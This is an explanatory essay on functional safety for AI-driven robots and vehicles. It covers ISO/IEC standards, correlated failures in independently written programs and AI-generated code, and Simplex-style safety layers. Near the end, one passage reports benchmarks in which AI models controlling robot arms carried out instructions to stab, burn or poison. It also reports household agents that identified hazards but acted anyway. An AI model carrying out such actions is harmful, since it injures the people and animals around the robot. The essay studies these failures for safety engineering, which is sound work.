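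ISO 21448, a 2022 standard for road vehicles, directly addresses this kind of failure. It covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a function that works as its developers built it but is not good enough for the situation. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know of them. Developers improve the function to deal with known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones. The kneeling worker would be an unknown situation until somebody thought of it or an accident revealed it. TR 5469 describes ISO 21448 as covering performance limitations, with an annex on machine learning. It is unclear from that description how ISO 21448 treats common causes, diversity between models, pretrained models or effects on a whole fleet.

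### What ISO/IEC TR 5469 adds

TR 5469, published in 2024, applies to AI in any industry. It is a technical report, so it offers guidance and examples, and nobody can claim to comply with it. Its central idea is to classify each use of AI in two ways.

The technology class depends on how far developers can apply existing functional safety standards. In Class I they can apply them fully, as with a simple linear function whose values an engineer has set by hand. In Class II the existing standards go only part of the way, but other methods can fill the gap. For Class III no adequate methods are known. The usage level describes what the AI does:

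| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and able to make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system without making such decisions, for example in diagnostics |
| B1 | A development tool for a function that can decide automatically |
| B2 | A development tool for a function that cannot |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly, for example by changing how often the machine needs it |
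| D | Isolated, with no effect on the safety function |

At level D, existing standards are enough for every class. At the other levels, Class II technology needs additional requirements and Class III has no accepted solution. The AI may keep learning in service only at level D. This restriction keeps the tested behaviour from drifting and keeps all the copies alike.

Neither scale reflects how many machines depend on the model, so an A1, Class II network has the same classification in one prototype as in a million vehicles.

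The additional methods for Class II begin with test data. Developers should have data for every hazardous scenario identified in the risk assessment, with enough variation within each one, and should check that small changes to the input do not alter the result. For medium requirements, an annex suggests pairwise coverage. If testers describe people by four attributes (posture, lighting, clothing and how much of the body is hidden) and each has five values, there are 625 combinations. As few as 25 well-chosen combinations can include every pair of values, so the tests are certain to include someone kneeling in dim light, but may not include someone kneeling in dim light behind a pallet. For high requirements, the developer can require every combination of three values. The choice depends on the system's "usage" and how severe the risk is. A developer could reasonably count fleet size as part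 of usage, but TR 5469 does not suggest it.

It also goes some way towards treating a model's errors statistically. A tester who shows a model 30,000 independent images of people and sees no miss can be 95% confident that the model misses fewer than one in 10,000 images of that kind. This does not set a hard upper limit on the error rate, and it holds only if the test images resemble those the model receives in service. TR 5469 recommends including rare, dangerous events in the test more often than they occur in service, in proportion to their risk. The result still does not show whether a fleet's misses would be spread across sites or concentrated at those where people kneel.

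TR 5469 covers common causes of failure and diversity in some depth, at least within one machine, and goes well beyond the diversity item in ISO 13849-1. It recommends combining redundancy with diversity, through different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware, sensors or kinds of AI. It adapts N-version programming, in which several teams write separate programs for the same job, to independently trained models. It also warns that comparing two models is a poor way to generate the expected answers for a test if both learned from the same data.

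The list describes how developers can make models different, but that doesn't guarantee the models will make different mistakes, and experiments with separately written programs give reason to doubt that they will. TR 5469 lets designers argue that redundant networks are free of common-cause failures if they test the networks and demonstrate this through simulation. But if the simulation contains no kneeling workers, two networks that both miss kneeling workers will still pass. The simulation gives useful evidence about the situations it includes, but not enough to establish "freedom from common cause failures".

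In its discussion of pretrained models, TR 5469 considers a measure from IEC 61508-3, the use of trusted or verified software elements, applicable to AI. It has no rule for deciding when a pretrained model can be trusted or what a buyer must check before retraining it. Its closest discussion of the danger of sharing models is a passage on deliberate attacks. An attacker can make a model misread an image by altering it slightly, or misread an object by putting a sticker on it, and the same methods often work on other models too. Because many developers take their models from public collections known as "model zoos", TR 5469 regards the practical use of these attacks as very likely and a significant threat. An ordinary object that happened to confuse a popular model would cause the same problem without an attacker, but the passage does not cover this case.

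One of the worked examples in TR 5469 is a robot that carries materials around a warehouse. Cameras send images to a neural network, which estimates how far away everything is. Ordinary software converts the result into a three-dimensional view, checks for a safety violation and, if it finds one, stops the motor. The network is at level A1 and in Class II. The list of questions for the analyst includes what images the network learned from, what happens if the warehouse looks different from them, and how to know when testing is complete. This list doesn't include diversity, though the one for the other example, a car, does.

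The robot receives its tasks and updates from a fleet management system, so the example involves a fleet. Yet the analysis assumes that the robot's safety functions are independent of one another and examines the stopping function on its own. It does not require anyone to check whether other robots in the fleet would fail to stop for the same person. Experience from many robots is used only through monitoring, where developers should use reported incidents to extend their test scenarios. This helps developers learn from the first accident, but it does not limit how many robots receive a model before then.

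### Turning the guidance into requirements

The car industry was the first to take up these ideas. ISO (2024) published ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, with requirements to which a company can claim conformity. *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, the original proposal for a cross-industry successor to TR 5469, published by the British standards body BSI, notes that the vehicle project took inspiration from TR 5469. According to the contents list in an ISO draft, ISO/PAS 8800 explains how to apply ISO 26262 to AI systems and how AI work relates to safety activities for the whole system, and it gives an example architecture. ISO sells the full text, and the free preview is not enough to establish how it deals with common causes, diversity between models, pretrained models or whole fleets.

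According to BSI's proposal, the successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is needed because general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI in safety-critical systems, which makes it difficult for industries to adopt AI. AI specialists and functional safety specialists are writing the new specification together. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* began as a single document but entered the work programme as three parts on 6 May 2024. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples.

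Part 3 is at the committee-draft stage, and ISO/IEC closed the comment period on 11 April 2026. The public listings show no dated step for Parts 1 and 2 after their registration in May 2024, although DIN, Germany's standards institute, opened a national project for Part 1, titled *Artificial intelligence*, in February 2025. In that project, DIN describes Part 1 as a document for use alongside the applicable functional safety standards, so a manufacturer would still take the PL or SIL of a robot's safety function from an assessment of one machine.

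The published scope for each part covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a development tool. None of the three scopes mentions common causes or shared models, though a scope statement would be unlikely to go into such detail. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* for Part 2 lists "the potential for systemic failures" among the problems that the series examines, but does not explain whether "systemic" refers to many machines failing together or to one system failing as a whole.

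## Whether a second program or AI model fails independently of the first

ISO/IEC TR 5469 recommends using diverse models so that one can detect a person another misses. Software engineers have used the same approach against ordinary program faults since the 1970s. In N-version programming, separately written programs run on the same input, and the system acts on the majority result. Some systems use only two programs. In a Swedish railway control system near Gothenburg, the signals turned red if their results differed.

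The benefit of a second program depends on how often both programs are wrong about the same input. If each fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, both fail on one in a million. The railway's comparison would not detect a joint failure if both programs gave the same wrong answer.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether engineers may multiply the probabilities in this way. They asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California at Irvine to each write a program for a simple anti-missile system, working alone. The program had to decide from a set of radar points whether to launch an interceptor. It output this decision and its intermediate results as 241 true-or-false values. Before entering the experiment,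 each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, because a common set could have filtered out the same faults from every program.

The 27 programs then ran on one million random inputs. Knight and Leveson compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests, and counted any difference in the 241 values as a failure. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, and Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

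Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision of the task. More than one student tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and the first program failed every time the second did. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder, so people make mistakes in the same places. Alternatively, testing may catch the mistakes that only one person makes and miss the common ones.

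Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, one of the originators of N-version programming, and several of his former students objected that the development process was too casual, the 200 acceptance tests too few and the problem too small. In their own experiment with six programs in six languages, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, because many of the faults that made their programs fail together had looked unrelated. The UCLA group had published no failure rates, and its 64-page specification prescribed so much of the design that the six programs had little room to differ. The stronger reply came from a second experiment, in which a NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 programs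 from four universities, developed by a method close to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

Voting did improve reliability in the 1986 experiment. A single program failed on 7 inputs in 10,000 on average, and a group of three failed on 0.4 in 10,000, about a 17-fold improvement. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the one problem they had tested and did not call the technique useless. They objected to relying on it for claims as strong as 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the level that aviation authorities expect for the most critical systems.

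### Why separate programs fail on the same inputs

A year earlier, Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, had shown that programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Imagine all the programs that competent programmers might write for a task, and let θ(x) be the share of them that fail on input x. An easy input has a θ near 0. A manufacturer who commissions two separate programs in effect draws two at random from this population. For a given input the draws are independent, so both programs fail with probability θ(x)². Averaging over the inputs that occur in service gives

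P(both fail) = E[θ²] = p² + Var(θ),

where p = E[θ] is the average failure probability of one program. The second equality is the definition of variance, rearranged. Since a variance cannot be negative, separately developed programs fail together at least as often, on average, as independence predicts. The two figures agree only if every input is equally hard. A particular pair may do better than the average, but nobody can count on that when ordering the programs.

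Suppose that 1% of inputs have θ = 0.1 and the rest have θ = 0. Then

p = 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001

E[θ²] = 0.01 × 0.1² = 10⁻⁴.

A designer who assumed independence would multiply the probabilities and expect both programs to fail together with probability p² = 10⁻⁶. They fail together 100 times as often, even though nine programs in ten are right on the hard inputs. If the first program fails, the input must be a hard one, so the chance that the second also fails rises from 0.001 to 0.1. This is equivalent to a beta factor of 10% in the hardware calculation.

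The same p can go with very different rates of joint failure:

| Which inputs are hard | Probability that both programs fail | Improvement over one program |
|---|---|---|
| All inputs, θ = 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 times |
| 1% of inputs, θ = 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ | 10 times |
| 0.2% of inputs, θ = 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 times |
| 0.1% of inputs, θ = 1 | 10⁻³ | none |

Two copies of one model that receive the same image behave as in the bottom row. Two different models would do the same if their developers had trained both without images of kneeling workers and both missed every kneeling worker.

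Adding programs to a majority vote makes it more reliable, but slowly. Eckhardt and Lee considered a population of programs with an average failure probability of p = 2 × 10⁻⁴, in which no more than a tenth of the programs failed on any one input. They calculated that a majority vote would need 17 programs to bring its failure probability below 10⁻⁹, compared with five if the programs failed independently. But on an input where more than half of the population fails, each additional pair of programs makes a wrong majority more likely.

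### Choosing methods with different weaknesses

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs that come from deliberately different methods. Method A now has its own difficulty function θ_A and method B has θ_B, and the probability of joint failure becomes

E[θ_A θ_B] = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. This could happen because, according to *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, a task that is difficult for one methodology may be easy for another. Littlewood points out in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that two programs could therefore, in theory, fail together less often than if they failed independently.

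The benefit of using two methods depends on how much their hard inputs overlap. Suppose each method has θ = 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 elsewhere. If no input is hard for both, the two programs never fail together. If 1% of A's hard inputs are also hard for B, joint failures occur at 10⁻⁶, the independent rate. If half of them are hard for both, joint failures occur at 5 × 10⁻⁵, half the rate for two programs from a single method. A designer who wants credit for diversity therefore has to know something about which inputs are hard for each method. Different programming languages or company names are weak evidence that the hard inputs differ.

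In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies the covariance formula to AI models that write software and AI models that check it for security flaws. Two companies with separate management and finances may still train on the same public data or adapt the same base model, and Ghanem argues that engineers should measure independence for each pair of models instead of inferring it from the organisation chart. The proposed measure divides the observed rate of joint failure by the rate expected if the failures were independent, so a value of 1 means independence. In the worked example above, it would be 100. The advice also suits robot makers, because perception modules from different suppliers may still share training data or a base model.

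Designers can also give the same program slightly different inputs. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) describes an experiment on the programs from the 1986 study. After a failure, the experimenters altered the input slightly and ran the same program again. The chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99%, depending on the fault. Similarly, when two cameras share one person-detection model, the second view may correct a miss caused by a reflection, but probably not one caused by a gap in the training data.

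### AI models that write programs

AI can write additional versions of a program at very little cost, which has revived interest in the old experiment. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated it with the original specification, the 200-test entry requirement and one million random inputs. They replaced the students with five coding tools using 23 AI models, each working in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the entry tests.

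More than half of these programs, 27, never failed. Two or more failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger. Programs from different tools and in different languages made this mistake. Of the 158 pairs of programs from different tools in which both failed at least once, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs.

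Ron and colleagues still regard the result as strong evidence for N-version programming. Across all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, the mean number of failures was 131, compared with 387 for a single program. But one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the 387. The mean for the other 47 programs is about 173, so the improvement over an ordinary program is much smaller than the averages suggest. Voting removed almost all of that program's failures but did little about the common mistake, because any group in which two members had made it could still fail on around 419 inputs.

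In a larger study, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) gave 224 programming-contest problems to twelve language models, in five programming languages and with three styles of instruction. They discarded the programs that failed any of three basic tests, then compared the rest in pairs. If one program fails 4 of a problem's 10 ordinary tests and another fails 5, they would be expected to share two failures by chance. On the ordinary tests, an average of 65.9% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance. For tests at the limits of what the problem allowed, such as the largest permitted input, the figure was 71.8%.

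In the same study, a single program solved its problem completely 88% of the time, and a voting group of five did so 91% of the time. That gain was 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. Groups of five from one model achieved only 24% of the possible improvement, while the best pairing of models achieved 69% with five programs. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language, and the style of instruction made almost no difference. However, the most reliable pairing was slightly less reliable than the best model alone (97% against 98%), so a buyer might gain more by choosing one good model than by combining it with a weaker one.

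The statistical test treats all tests of the same kind as equally hard. Some of the measured correlation may therefore come from some tests being harder than others, and not from any special similarity between the AI models. This makes little difference to a designer, because hard inputs are what make separate programs fail together in Eckhardt and Lee's model. But it means the 65.9% does not measure how much the models have copied from common training data.

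When the researchers examined about 650 faulty programs by hand, they also found that different-looking failures often had the same cause. In one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns, but most contained the same error of relying on a grid's overall size and ignoring its layout. A test team that saw 16 patterns might well have concluded that the programs were diverse.

It is unclear whether better models will fail more independently. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because the stronger models avoided simple errors that all the weak ones made. Ghanem reports that Goel and colleagues found the opposite, with errors becoming more correlated as language models grew more capable. The two groups used different tasks and measures, and Nogueira and colleagues left out the largest models, partly because of their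 cost. Neither result can safely be used to predict how the next generation of models will behave.

### From text and code to images

Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, came closer to the problem of perception by testing image classifiers. They work for the insurers Munich Re and Hartford Steam Boiler, which have an interest in whether many customers could suffer a loss at once. They trained several kinds of model on the same 2,000 small photographs of objects such as cars and aeroplanes, then checked which of 500 further images each model got wrong. The errors of two convolutional networks, the type of neural network long used for images, were highly correlated with each other but only weakly correlated with those of the other types. Correlations were more widespread among eight language models adapted to classify financial news, probably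 because all eight have a similar internal design.

Li and colleagues also adapted common base models to four different image tasks, much as several robot makers might each adapt one parent model. Error rates on the four tasks tended to rise and fall together as the researchers changed the base model, which shows that a base model that suits one task tends to suit others. A safety engineer would ask whether two adapted models would miss the same person, but the results don't show this because the researchers tested each model on its own set of images. They also did not try to get the best accuracy, so the correlations might change in models good enough for a product.

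None of these experiments involved a robot's person detector or a model that controls movement, so only the mechanism carries over to those systems. The formula for joint failure applies to images as well as code, and perception models from different companies can share training data, base models and designs, as language models do.

The numbers carry over to robots much less well. Contest programs all start from the same text, but one robot can combine sensors that work on different physical principles. Nogueira and colleagues also excluded problems that nearly all programs solved or nearly all failed, while a warehouse robot's images are mostly easy, with a few very hard ones. And a robot usually captures a person in many successive images, so missing the person in one may not matter. The relevant rate is how often both channels miss the person for long enough to prevent a timely stop. It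 could be higher or lower than any rate in the coding studies, and developers would have to measure it on the actual channels.

### Camera, lidar and radar in one car

Carmakers already face this measurement problem. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind BMW's first "Level 3" system, which lets drivers take their eyes off the road in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They consider redundancy essential because a carmaker that tested only the finished vehicle would need a large fleet and many years to show that the vehicle was safe.

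Their introductory example has a camera, a radar and a lidar, which measures distance with laser light. The car brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. A sensor with k misses in n encounters gets an estimated failure probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2), so that a sensor with no misses does not count as perfect. The three estimates are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

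p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵.

To reach the same estimate by testing the whole system, BMW would need about 100,000 encounters without a failure, 100 times as many. Werling and colleagues treat the sensors' failures as independent because the sensors work on different physical principles. They call this an assumption for a first analysis and warn that their numbers are simplified.

The full framework goes beyond that assumption. Engineers look for factors that influence performance, analyse dependence between the channels and build statistical models of both the factors and the sensor failures. They then simulate the car many times in each hazardous scenario. Simulation can represent dependence because all three sensors are in the same simulated weather. According to the paper, ISO 21448 suggests dividing a risk target for the whole vehicle into targets for its components but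 is vague about how to do it, and ISO/PAS 8800 presupposes that somebody has already done so.

A simulation still needs a figure for how often the sensors fail together, and this is hard to obtain. Suppose that heavy spray from other vehicles is present in 1% of encounters, that each sensor then misses one pedestrian in ten, and that none of them misses anyone otherwise. Each sensor misses one pedestrian in 1,000 on average, which agrees well with the results in BMW's example. In spray, the chance that at least two miss the same pedestrian is

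3 × 0.1² − 2 × 0.1³ = 0.028,

so over all encounters it is 2.8 × 10⁻⁴, about 25 times the estimate that assumed independence. But 1,000 encounters would include only about ten in spray. In three such samples out of four, no two sensors would miss the same pedestrian, and the engineers would see nothing to contradict their assumption.

More data would settle the matter, but a stricter claim needs proportionally more trials without a failure, as with proof from years of use. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that 99% confidence in a failure probability of 10⁻³ takes about 4,600 such trials, so 10⁻⁵ takes about 460,000. An engineer who tried to confirm the car's joint failure rate directly would therefore have to run the trials that redundancy was supposed to make unnecessary.

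The engineer can save most of that effort by testing in spray on purpose. If spray occurs only 1% of the time, its contribution stays below 10⁻⁵ overall as long as the sensors fail together in fewer than one spray encounter in 1,000. Showing this takes about 4,600 encounters in spray. This works only for conditions that somebody has thought of, which may not include a gap in the training data common to all three sensors.

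## Keeping the AI separate from the safety functions

Showing that two AI models or sensors rarely miss the same person takes a lot of testing. Many safety engineers would avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety functions. The AI performs the task, and a separate safety layer limits how fast the robot moves, how hard it pushes and how close it comes to people. A fault in a shared model could then make ten thousand robots work badly, but each robot's safety layer would still keep that robot within those limits.

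EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* (2026) takes the position in its title that AI should be kept out of safety functions. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* calls for zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter, and for a physical brake that works when the AI fails.

### An AI-driven arm under ISO 10218

Suppose a robot arm sorts parts beside a worker, with no fence between them. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218 includes methods for this situation from an earlier ISO specification, ISO/TS 15066. With speed and separation monitoring, the arm has to slow down or stop before the worker can reach it. With power and force limiting, the arm may touch the worker, but not hard enough to injure them.

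The AI model receives camera images and sends target positions to the arm's motion controller many times a second. A separate safety controller, usually with two channels, reads sensors in the joints and a laser scanner that measures the distance to anything nearby. None of these signals passes through the model. The integrator, the company that builds the complete system, sets and locks limits on the arm's speed and the worker's distance from it. If either is outside its limit, the safety controller stops the motors, and the model cannot override the stop.

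The integrator calculates the minimum distance roughly as

S = v_h(t_r + t_s) + v_r t_r + d_s + C.

Here v_h is the worker's walking speed, normally taken as 1.6 metres per second, and v_r is the speed of the arm. The system takes a time t_r to react and t_s to stop the arm, which travels a distance d_s while braking. C allows for measurement errors and for how far a hand can reach past the sensor before the sensor detects it. If the arm moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes in 0.4 seconds and needs an allowance of 0.4 metres, then

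S = 1.6 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4 = 1.5 metres.

At a quarter of that speed, with the same braking force, the distance falls to about 0.76 metres. The arm can therefore keep working when the worker comes closer, as long as it slows down first.

The formula does not depend on why the arm moved. The integrator can therefore test the safety layer with the fastest movement the motors can produce, without knowing which movements the model will choose. The assessment also remains valid when the supplier replaces the model, which is very useful if new versions come out every month.

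The safety layers also protect a whole fleet better than a comparison between two AI models could. Suppose a bad update makes 10,000 arms reach too fast towards people on the same morning. Each safety layer fails from hardware faults at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a daily test finds any failure. On average, the chance that a given layer is out of action at that moment is

10⁻⁷ × 24 ÷ 2 = 1.2 × 10⁻⁶,

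so the expected number of unprotected arms is 0.012. Even if only a yearly inspection could find the failures, the number would be about four. The model's fault is common to all the arms, but a burnt-out relay in one safety controller has no connection with the relays in the others.

Omron's *Can Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Robot Systems Manage the Functional Safety Parts?* reaches the same conclusion by arguing that engineers cannot assess AI as a safety-related part. One reason it gives is that two redundant AI systems may produce different outputs from the same input, so a difference between them does not reveal a fault. This reason does not apply to identical models without added randomness, which agree even when both are wrong. The paper's stronger reason is that an AI model has no constant failure rate to use in the calculations.

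Even a separate AI can affect the safety layer indirectly, which is why ISO/IEC TR 5469 has a usage level for AI outside the safety function. A new version of the model might bring robot arms close to people ten times as often. If each approach triggers a switch that used to be triggered 40,000 times a year, the switch's mean time to dangerous failure drops from 500 years to 50. A Category 2 system might also no longer test itself 100 times as often as it has to act. The integrator can allow for this by limiting how often the safety layer may intervene before someone investigates.

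### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha introduced a general form of this arrangement in software engineering, called the Simplex architecture. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify runs the machine, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller when the machine approaches an unsafe condition. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), which Sha co-authored, extends the idea to driverless vehicles and proves what it guarantees.

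Their work builds on Perception Simplex, in which a conventional algorithm looks for obstacles in the measurements of a lidar. The algorithm cannot tell a worker from a pallet, but it is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x whenever

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. As an illustration, let k be 0.02 and b be 0.1 metres. The algorithm would then be certain to detect a kneeling worker one metre tall at up to 45 metres, but a person lying down, 0.3 metres high, only within 10 metres. A vehicle that brakes at 5 m/s² can stop within 10 metres from at most 36 km/h, even if it reacts instantly. The guarantee therefore comes with a maximum speed. A gap in the AI's training data does not matter here, because the algorithm only has to establish that something is in the way.

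*Synergistic Simplex* adds communication in both directions. When the AI proposes an action, the safety layer checks it against a set of constraints. If the action fails the check, the safety layer sends the constraints back and the AI may propose another. If that one fails too, the safety layer carries out its own action, such as braking. The guarantee rests on three assumptions:

- The check never accepts an action that violates the constraints.
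- The machine starts in a region of states where the safety layer always has a safe action available, and that action keeps the machine in the region.
- The safety layer operates only in conditions for which it was designed.

Bansal and colleagues prove that the machine then always carries out an action that satisfies the constraints. If the machine performs the AI's original action or its second attempt, that action has passed the check, so it is safe by the first assumption. Otherwise the machine performs the safety layer's own action, which is safe by the second assumption. The proof does not depend on any fact about the AI, so it holds whether the same faulty model runs in one vehicle or a million.

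But the theorem covers only one action at a time. Accelerating on an empty road might satisfy every constraint at that moment and still leave the vehicle going too fast to stop a second later. So the constraints must also exclude actions that leave no safe action afterwards. The engineers who write the constraints have to ensure this, for example with a speed limit like the one in Perception Simplex.

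The researchers tested the safety layer in simulation by making the AI miss a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the vehicle's lane, the AI alone collided in all ten runs, and neither version with a safety layer collided. With the obstacle beside the lane, Perception Simplex braked so cautiously that the vehicle completed only one run in ten. When the safety layer also used the AI's estimate of where the lane was, the vehicle completed seven in ten.

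Using that estimate puts AI back into the safety layer. Bansal and colleagues allow it because finding the lane is "independent" of finding obstacles, meaning that neither function receives the other's output. This condition is weaker than the statistical independence that Knight and Leveson tested. In the simulated vehicle, one AI model performs both functions from the same sensors, so an unusual scene could cause errors in both.

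The paper does calculate what happens then. Let f₁ be the chance that a lane error leads to a failure of the vehicle, f₂ the chance that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the chance that a lane error corrupts the safety layer. If the AI gets both the lane and the obstacle wrong, the probability of a failure is

f₁ for Perception Simplex,

f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ for the new design, and

f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ for the AI alone.

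If each chance is one half, these come to 0.5, 0.625 and 0.75. The guarantee doesn't cover this double error, and the paper doesn't estimate how often it would occur.

The paper also proves that the safety layer must not use the output of any function that the AI's obstacle detector depends on, since one fault could then disable both. A lidar shared by both layers poses the same problem, but the paper assumes that no sensor fails. It also assumes that obstacles are stationary. The guarantee still holds if they are moving away, but it does not cover a worker who steps in front of a vehicle.

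### Harm at a safe speed

Suppose a hospital robot misreads a label and hands a nurse the wrong medicine. It moves slowly, grips the bottle gently and stops at the right distance from the nurse. Every action satisfies the constraints, so the Simplex theorem holds, but the patient is still harmed. If a hundred hospitals use the same model, each robot may misread that label the same way, and none of the safety layers will record anything unusual.

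Designers can sometimes write a simple check for such a hazard. A barcode scanner, for example, could compare the bottle with the prescription without using the AI. This works because the pharmacy has already given every bottle a code and someone has recorded which code is right. A robot that tidies a kitchen has no such list, so to avoid putting a pressurised can on a hot stove, it has to recognise the can and the stove and predict what heat would do to the can.

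Force limits have a related weakness because they depend on the shape of whatever touches the person. An integrator therefore has to assess the tool and the workpiece along with the arm. A force of 50 newtons spread over one square centimetre may be only uncomfortable, but a blade that concentrates it on a hundredth of that area produces 100 times the pressure. An integrator can deal with the edges of metal brackets if the arm will only ever hold those, but an arm controlled by a general-purpose model may pick up anything within reach, including a knife.

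That leaves the model's own judgement, which is not reliable enough to serve as a protective measure. The RoboHarm benchmark tests whether AI models refuse dangerous instructions when they control robot arms. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit safety refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them by one model on one task. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (Sun, Leet and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the benchmark's developers, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol refused every such request in text and none on the real robot.

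Similarly, AI agents can recognize household hazards but often go ahead anyway. *Look Before You Jump In* (2026) describes 91 dangerous scenes in a simulator, such as one where the robot is told to close a microwave while a cat is in the way of the door. When asked directly, ten of twelve AI agents judged more than 87% of the dangerous instructions to be risky. When the same agents controlled the robot, only two refused in more than 70% of attempts. The vision-language-action models almost never refused, and caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. Further training on the tasks made them more harmful.

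### When the safety function needs AI

The laser scanner beside the sorting arm stops the arm when anything comes too close. In a factory where driverless trucks deliver parts to the arm all day, it stops for every truck, which is a nuisance. To stop the arm only for people, the safety function has to tell a person from a truck, which is usually done with an AI model.

*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, by Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, describes such a system at the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS. Three ceiling cameras watch a robot arm, and an AI model triggers a safety stop when it detects a person. A truck does not trigger the stop, because a collision with the arm would not injure anyone. The model is therefore part of the safety function, and the researchers set it a target of PL b, or fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

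They tested it on 2,520 images containing 7,532 people, many of them partly hidden or unusually dressed, and it missed 1,897, or about 25%. The researchers then considered combining successive images. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing the same person in nine images in a row would be

0.2518⁹ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶,

which is below 10⁻⁵. However, this is a probability per encounter, whereas a performance level is a rate per hour. If people approach the arm ten times an hour, the result is 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, which is only in the band for PL a. Waiting for nine images also takes time. At 30 images a second, a person walks nearly half a metre before the ninth.

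The larger problem is that errors across the nine images may not be independent. Kurzidem and colleagues say the calculation is valid only without systematic errors, and they found several, such as when a person bends down to tie a shoe or is largely hidden behind a box. Someone tying a shoe looks much the same in all nine images. If the model fails to detect 1% of approaching people in any image, ten approaches an hour lead to one miss every ten hours on average, however many images it combines.

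Their remedy partly restores the separation. A conventional algorithm detects movement in the images and serves as a fallback when the AI fails to recognise a person in an unusual pose. It should notice a worker who bends down, though perhaps not one who lies unconscious on the floor. It will also notice the trucks, so the designers have to decide when movement alone should stop the arm. If any movement stops it, the fallback is sound, but the arm again stops for every truck.

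The project followed the development process in ISO/PAS 8800, which was written for road vehicles. According to the researchers, the machinery standards hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software and give little guidance on which models are suitable, how to reduce errors or how to measure safety. The researchers therefore had to work out for themselves how a percentage of missed people relates to a performance level, and they made their calculation error in that step.

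### Robots that fall when they stop

The sorting arm is bolted to the floor, and brakes hold its joints in place if the safety controller cuts the power. A humanoid robot has to keep moving its legs to stay upright, so cutting the power may make it fall on the person the safety controller is meant to protect. If the centre of mass of a 70 kg robot falls 0.8 metres, it releases about 550 joules, as much as a 28 kg sack falling two metres.

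In the terms of the Simplex theorem, the second assumption fails, because stopping the motors is no longer an action that keeps the machine in a safe state. The robot might instead stand still with its motors on, step back or lower itself to the ground. But all of these require the balance controller to keep working, which makes it part of the safety function. If that controller is a learned model copied to every robot of the type, the shared AI is back inside the safety layer. A false alarm can also do harm if it makes robots fall at many sites. (Stopping is a problem for automated vehicles too, since a vehicle that stops in traffic can block an ambulance.)

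ISO is developing a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability", which need continuous control to stay upright, whether they move on legs, wheels or in some other way. The standard was still in development in June 2026, when the chip company NVIDIA described itself as an active contributor. Until ISO publishes it, a humanoid maker has to use ISO 12100 and the functional safety standards to argue that its robot is safe, without a type-C standard that defines a safe stop for such a robot.

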